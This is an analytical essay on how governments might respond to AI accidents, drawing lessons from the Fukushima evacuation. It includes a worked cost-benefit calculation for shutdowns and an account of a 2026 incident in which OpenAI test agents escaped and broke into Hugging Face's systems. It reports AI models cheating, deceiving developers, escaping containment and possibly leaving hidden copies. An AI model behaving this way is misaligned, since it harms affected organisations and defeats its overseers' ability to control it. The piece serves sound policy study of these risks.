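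The Just Security article recommends modest measures: the government should keep its experts, test the most advanced models, set up a central system for reporting AI incidents and agree response plans with industry, so that nobody has to improvise in a crisis. These measures are meant partly to avoid strict regulation, which the article counts among the harms of an accident.

For some people, avoiding a disaster is reason enough to want the same prevention, regardless of the industry's reputation. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn* reports that speakers at a technology conference in Singapore urged governments to build in safety and accountability before a major disaster. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, wants AI companies to copy the layers of safeguards in aviation and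 nuclear power.

### The danger of doing too little

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI incidents will provoke too little response, rather than a backlash. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that a warning shot, meaning an AI incident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from, would make governments take the danger seriously. They point out that models have already cheated on coding tasks, deceived their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the world's response has been "a collective shrug".

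One reason for their doubt is that engineers can learn from an accident only if they understand the machine. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to particular wires and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside.

They also expect people to draw the wrong conclusion from an AI disaster. An AI capable of taking over the world would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any recoverable disaster would involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world quickly needed better AI to defend itself. The main precedent these writers cite is Covid. Governments did not respond by banning the riskiest experiments on viruses, even though researchers still debate whether the virus leaked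 from a laboratory.

Their examples don't include Fukushima or nuclear power. Fukushima would be an awkward example for them because it shows that people sometimes react strongly to a limited disaster. The accident killed no member of the public through acute radiation sickness, but it led governments on two continents to close reactors. The two authors don't claim that the reaction will always be weak, though. They also fear a response that "ends up backfiring disastrously", and they recall that the United States answered the September 11 attacks by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq.

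The fear of doing too little became more common after OpenAI models broke out of a test and into another company's systems in July 2026. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) predicts that later failures will have far greater consequences. Lovely (2026) goes further in *We have started losing control of AI. It’s time to shut it down*. He believes that people lost control of these systems "basically as soon as it became possible". Williams (2026) doesn't mention Fukushima in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*. His title is as alarming as Lovely's, but he asks for much less. He rejects a ban and wants "rules proportional to the risk", like those for aviation, banking and nuclear power, with light oversight for low-risk tools and independent testing for powerful ones.

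### What people overlooked before the accident

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on Fukushima itself more than any other AI paper, but it focuses on the years before the 2011 accident. It compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by an AI system whose goals conflict with ours. It cites the researchers Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Operators and officials followed the formal procedures while serious safety problems went unaddressed. The paper's case study of nuclear energy leaves out the evacuation deaths.

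They think AI companies could repeat the pattern, above all when they use their most advanced models internally, out of regulators' sight, to help build the next ones. A company could complete every item on a safety checklist and still avoid asking whether its staff understood what those models were doing. They want each company to record how it dealt with safety problems, which risks it accepted and why. A federal body could certify the companies that do this well. As an example of an incentive, they point to a 1957 American law that limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident.

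The history supports these writers. *Asking the unasked questions* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021) blames "grossly inadequate preparation" and a deep belief among operators and regulators that the plants were almost "absolutely safe". Because of that belief, Fukushima Daiichi's defences were far too low for the tsunami.

Complacency also helps to explain the evacuation deaths. Another article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes how the myth of absolute safety made it easier for companies to find sites for their plants. Officials did not want to prepare residents for an accident, because that would have meant admitting that one could happen. So when the reactors failed, no one had a plan for emptying a hospital. Grimston may have had this in mind when he blamed "what preceded" the evacuation. The role of complacency is also the most useful thing AI writers could learn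 from the deaths, and it counts against using them to argue for doing less about safety.

### Where the positions agree

On this view, strict prevention and a measured emergency response complement each other. A regulator who takes preventing accidents seriously is also more likely to plan for one, and a good plan makes a panicky response less likely. Kierans and colleagues could accept everything on Maharaj's list. The incident reports proposed in Just Security would help expose the uncomfortable knowledge that people prefer to overlook.

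Some writers already combine the positions. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) do so in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, and CNAS, which published the report, wants the government to "prepare at once" without "onerous regulations". Janet Egan later co-wrote the 2026 article urging Washington to heed the warning shot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, which is among the most drastic measures anyone proposes. It also calls for a review of how people have responded to past emergencies and catastrophes, and Fukushima would belong in that review.

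The public debate makes this common ground hard to see. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: one from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster technological progress, and one from researchers concerned with present harms such as bias and surveillance. It finds that each presents the future of AI as more or less fixed unless the world adopts its remedy. Someone who sees only a choice between a global off switch and unrestrained growth has little reason to ask how to design an off switch that doesn't hurt the people who depend on the system.

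Even perfect emergency planning would not settle whether a long halt to AI development is a harm caused by the response to an accident or the goal of that response. Just Security regards a public revolt that stalled AI for decades as a disaster in itself, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome one if it stopped the race to superintelligence. The answer depends on how dangerous AI is, and people disagree about that far more than they ever did about the dangers of caesium.

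## When a drastic response to an AI accident would be justified

A drastic response is justified if it prevents more harm than it causes. For the nursing homes near Fukushima, researchers could estimate both afterwards from radiation doses and death rates. How far this reasoning applies to AI depends on whether anyone can measure the harm as it unfolds, whether people can undo it, whether it grows while they wait, who depends on the system, and who can end the emergency measure.

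### How an AI accident differs from a reactor accident

Radiation is fairly easy to measure once someone has an instrument in the right place, as happened in Namie four days after the earthquake. No comparable measurement exists for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

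*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates incidents by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It also warns that without an agreed definition, people may "cry wolf" over minor failures and make everyone sceptical of serious ones. The two ratings help sort hypothetical scenarios, but during a real incident someone would still have to guess what the system would do next.

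Some harm from AI is easy to undo. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it can't recall a copy of a model from computers it doesn't control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency framework on this difference. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a response plan, and if it would be impossible, they can only try to prevent the situation beforehand. The response may also do permanent harm. Patients died on the buses during the Fukushima evacuation, whereas the contamination fades as the caesium decays.

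Waiting could also do more harm in some AI accidents than it would have done near Fukushima. Delaying the evacuation of nursing homes there by three months would have exposed residents to very little additional radiation. An AI system working against its developers could spend those months copying itself or gaining access to vital infrastructure. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can find and switch off. Officials who waited for better evidence might miss that period. Other AI accidents would stop as soon as someone disconnected the systems involved, for example if several trading programs had triggered one another's trades.

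At Futaba Hospital, the evacuation most endangered patients who couldn't manage without the staff it removed. Shutting down AI would likewise most endanger people with no working substitute for it. Shutting down the networks or power stations that AI runs on would also endanger many people who had never used AI. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital networks for days could break supply chains, and that losing power could stop life-support equipment.

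Japan's government could use radiation dose measurements to decide when to end the evacuation, though ending it still took years. Before ending an AI shutdown, officials would need to know that no copy of the system had survived. A lack of activity wouldn't prove this, because a hidden copy might restart once the networks came back. Gruetzemacher concludes that the surest remedy is to replace the equipment or leave it off indefinitely, and doubts that any government would do so in response to anything less than a near-existential disaster.

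Harm that spreads and can't be undone is a reason to act faster than the evidence from Fukushima would suggest. But poor measurements, widespread dependence on AI and the lack of a clear end point make it more likely that the response will do more harm than the accident.

### A worked example

Suppose a response costs C. Without it, there is a chance p that the accident escalates and does harm H, and the response would prevent a share r of that harm. It is worth taking if:

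p × r × H > C

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Costs and harms are both in deaths.

In a hypothetical case, a nursing home with 100 residents is near a failing reactor that has a 1 in 10 chance of a large release. A release would kill 20 of the residents if they stayed, and evacuating would save nine-tenths of those lives. Evacuation therefore prevents 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 deaths on average. If a rushed journey would kill 12 people, the residents should stay. If the home has suitable vehicles and beds waiting elsewhere, and the journey would kill one person, they should go. Preparation alone changes the decision, because the reactor is equally dangerous in both cases.

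Suppose an AI system may have copied itself to computers around the world, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. Shutting down networks for a week would have a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe. The shutdown would prevent 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000,000 = 5,000 deaths on average. If it killed 1,000 people through failed hospital systems and missed deliveries, it would still be justified, because it would prevent five times as many deaths on average as it caused.

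The 1 in 1,000 estimate is the weak point, because nobody has a record of thousands of such escapes from which to work out how often they end in catastrophe. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the shutdown prevents 500 deaths and causes 1,000. Below 1 in 5,000, it causes more deaths than it prevents, and no expert can reliably tell these chances apart. A larger H makes the problem worse. If the catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million guess would justify the same shutdown, and so almost any scare would justify it.

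Even if the estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right, 999 of every 1,000 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and each would kill 1,000 people. After two of these, a government probably wouldn't be able to order a third.

A staged, reversible response makes the guess matter less. Suppose officials first isolate the system and take its service offline for two days, which causes 10 deaths, while investigators look for copies elsewhere. Suppose also that the investigators always recognise a real impending catastrophe and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of false alarms. Officials shut down the networks only if the investigators confirm the danger.

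| Chance of catastrophe | Average deaths prevented | Net result of immediate shutdown | Net result of staged response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 lives saved | About 4,980 saved |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 500 lives lost | About 480 saved |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 950 lives lost | About 30 saved |

The staged response does better in every row, but only because the first stage keeps the system from spreading while investigators check. If the system spreads anyway and the later shutdown works half as often, then at a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe the staged response saves about 2,480 lives on average, while an immediate shutdown would save 4,000. At 1 in 10,000, it is still better to check first. Skipping the check is therefore justified only when the danger is growing fast and the chance of catastrophe is fairly high, and officials would have to guess at both.

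### The responses on offer

The proposed measures vary enormously in cost. This is a rough comparison:

| Response | Who would bear the harm | How easily officials could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to one model | Its legitimate users, including security teams | Easily |
| Pause training or internal tests | The developer, and people who would have benefited sooner | Easily |
| Take a widely used service offline | Anyone without a backup | Easily, unless copies may exist elsewhere |
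| Shut down networks | Patients, shops, banks and most other users | With difficulty, because a hidden copy could return |
| Shut down power | Potentially billions of people | With great difficulty, and after many deaths |

Pausing training does little harm by these standards because nobody depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. A pause is useful for preventing the next accident, but it can't stop a system that has already escaped, so its r in the formula is close to zero for the current accident.

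Gruetzemacher sorts the emergency measures into three classes. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next restrict networks, groups of data centres or robots, and the most extreme shut down power and production. The threshold for using each class should roughly match the damage the measure itself would do. This rule is sensible, but it leaves out the probability that the incident will cause that much damage. If officials wait until the damage has happened, they may be too late, and if they act on predicted damage, they have to guess. Gruetzemacher wants "extremely high-confidence verification" before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, and concedes that it may be unlikely to come quickly.

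Officials may also have no intermediate options. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre would probably have spread to many, so officials might have to go straight from a local measure to a very broad one. That would remove much of the advantage of responding in stages.

For accidents with no hostile system behind them, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the mechanism that stops a nuclear reactor. But Fukushima's reactors shut down automatically and still melted down. Against a system that resists, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps, each authorised at a higher level than the one before and kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The framework doesn't include a way for officials to tell the two kinds of accident apart in time.

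The most extreme options are for an AI that has already spread worldwide. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete network shutdown particularly difficult. In the formula, C would be huge and r doubtful.

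Reducing C in advance is easier to justify. Gruetzemacher wants governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and power so that people can survive an emergency shutdown. This is like having beds ready before evacuating a nursing home. Gruetzemacher also hopes that this preparation would make leaders more willing to act, which is a benefit only if they act on real dangers. Somani and colleagues ask developers to prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, and to set and practise escalation procedures. *Infinite Potential* (2025), a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes four exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

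Ortega wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering them, and cites two nuclear evacuations as precedents for containing an accident. Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the Soviet authorities emptied the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours. People draw the opposite lesson from the deaths at Fukushima, which they treat as a warning about the response. The first evacuation order there came six hours after the earthquake, and the patients at Futaba Hospital did not need a faster one. Ortega's other example, the closure of American airspace within an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center, is a better model because planes could land safely and officials could reopen the skies within days.

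Governments have so far done more about reporting AI incidents than about containing them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that China's national emergency plan now lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official Chinese guidance for AI services covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, with four levels of severity. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

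Zhang and colleagues prefer prevention, which they compare to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model is found to have certain dangerous abilities. This would partly solve the problem of having to guess p, since people could debate the thresholds calmly before an emergency. But a model's abilities are a poor guide to how likely it is to use them.

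### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The damage was limited. CNAS reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, fixed the vulnerabilities and informed law enforcement. Slow detection was a much more serious problem. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told it. An emergency plan would have been useless until then. A 24-hour reporting deadline wouldn't have helped either if it began only when the company discovered the incident.

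OpenAI responded mainly with investigation and repair. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing similar problems. The company did not list withdrawing a model from public use, although one of the models involved was already public.

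Officials first asked for information. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve all its materials on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Lawsuits followed, including one that a legal nonprofit filed against OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says the group is relying on a new state law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

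California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about it. The state wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and then obstructed the state's investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that, it says, every major AI lab has found. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* gives some support for that, reporting that Anthropic found several of its own models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments.

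Many commentators thought the response was too weak. CNAS asked for mandatory reporting that covers models companies use only internally. It also wanted more money for the federal centre that evaluates advanced AI, which has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with $88 million for its British counterpart. One of the independent investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington a week after the disclosure to push for the quick release of the company's latest model.

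Apart from OpenAI's objection to the lawsuits, there was little complaint of overreaction, perhaps because nobody had done anything drastic. The nearest criticism was of existing safety restrictions. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts that when Hugging Face's security team investigated the break-in, safety controls on commercial AI services blocked its work, and it used a Chinese model instead. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models most capable of cyberattacks, although nobody can predict who will need them for defence. As at Futaba Hospital, but on a smaller scale and without deaths, a precaution took help away from the people in trouble.

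On the evidence so far, the critics who wanted a stronger response were right about testing, but a general shutdown would not have been justified. Taking a public AI service offline would have hurt its users without undoing a break-in that was already over. Pausing the risky tests would have delayed some of OpenAI's research and harmed almost nobody, so even a small chance of a worse escape would have justified it. If California is right that OpenAI's agents had already got into other organisations' systems and that the company ignored signs of escape, the case for a pause was strong before the attack on Hugging Face. The 80 or more losses of control that the state alleges also start to provide the record needed to apply the formula, though they show only how often agents escape, not how often an escape leads to catastrophe.

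It would have been harder to say when the tests could safely resume. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has since called for deeper investigations to check whether a developer's remedies address the causes. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If California wins its injunction, a judge may have to decide when OpenAI's testing is safe enough, with no numerical limit like 20 mSv a year to go by.
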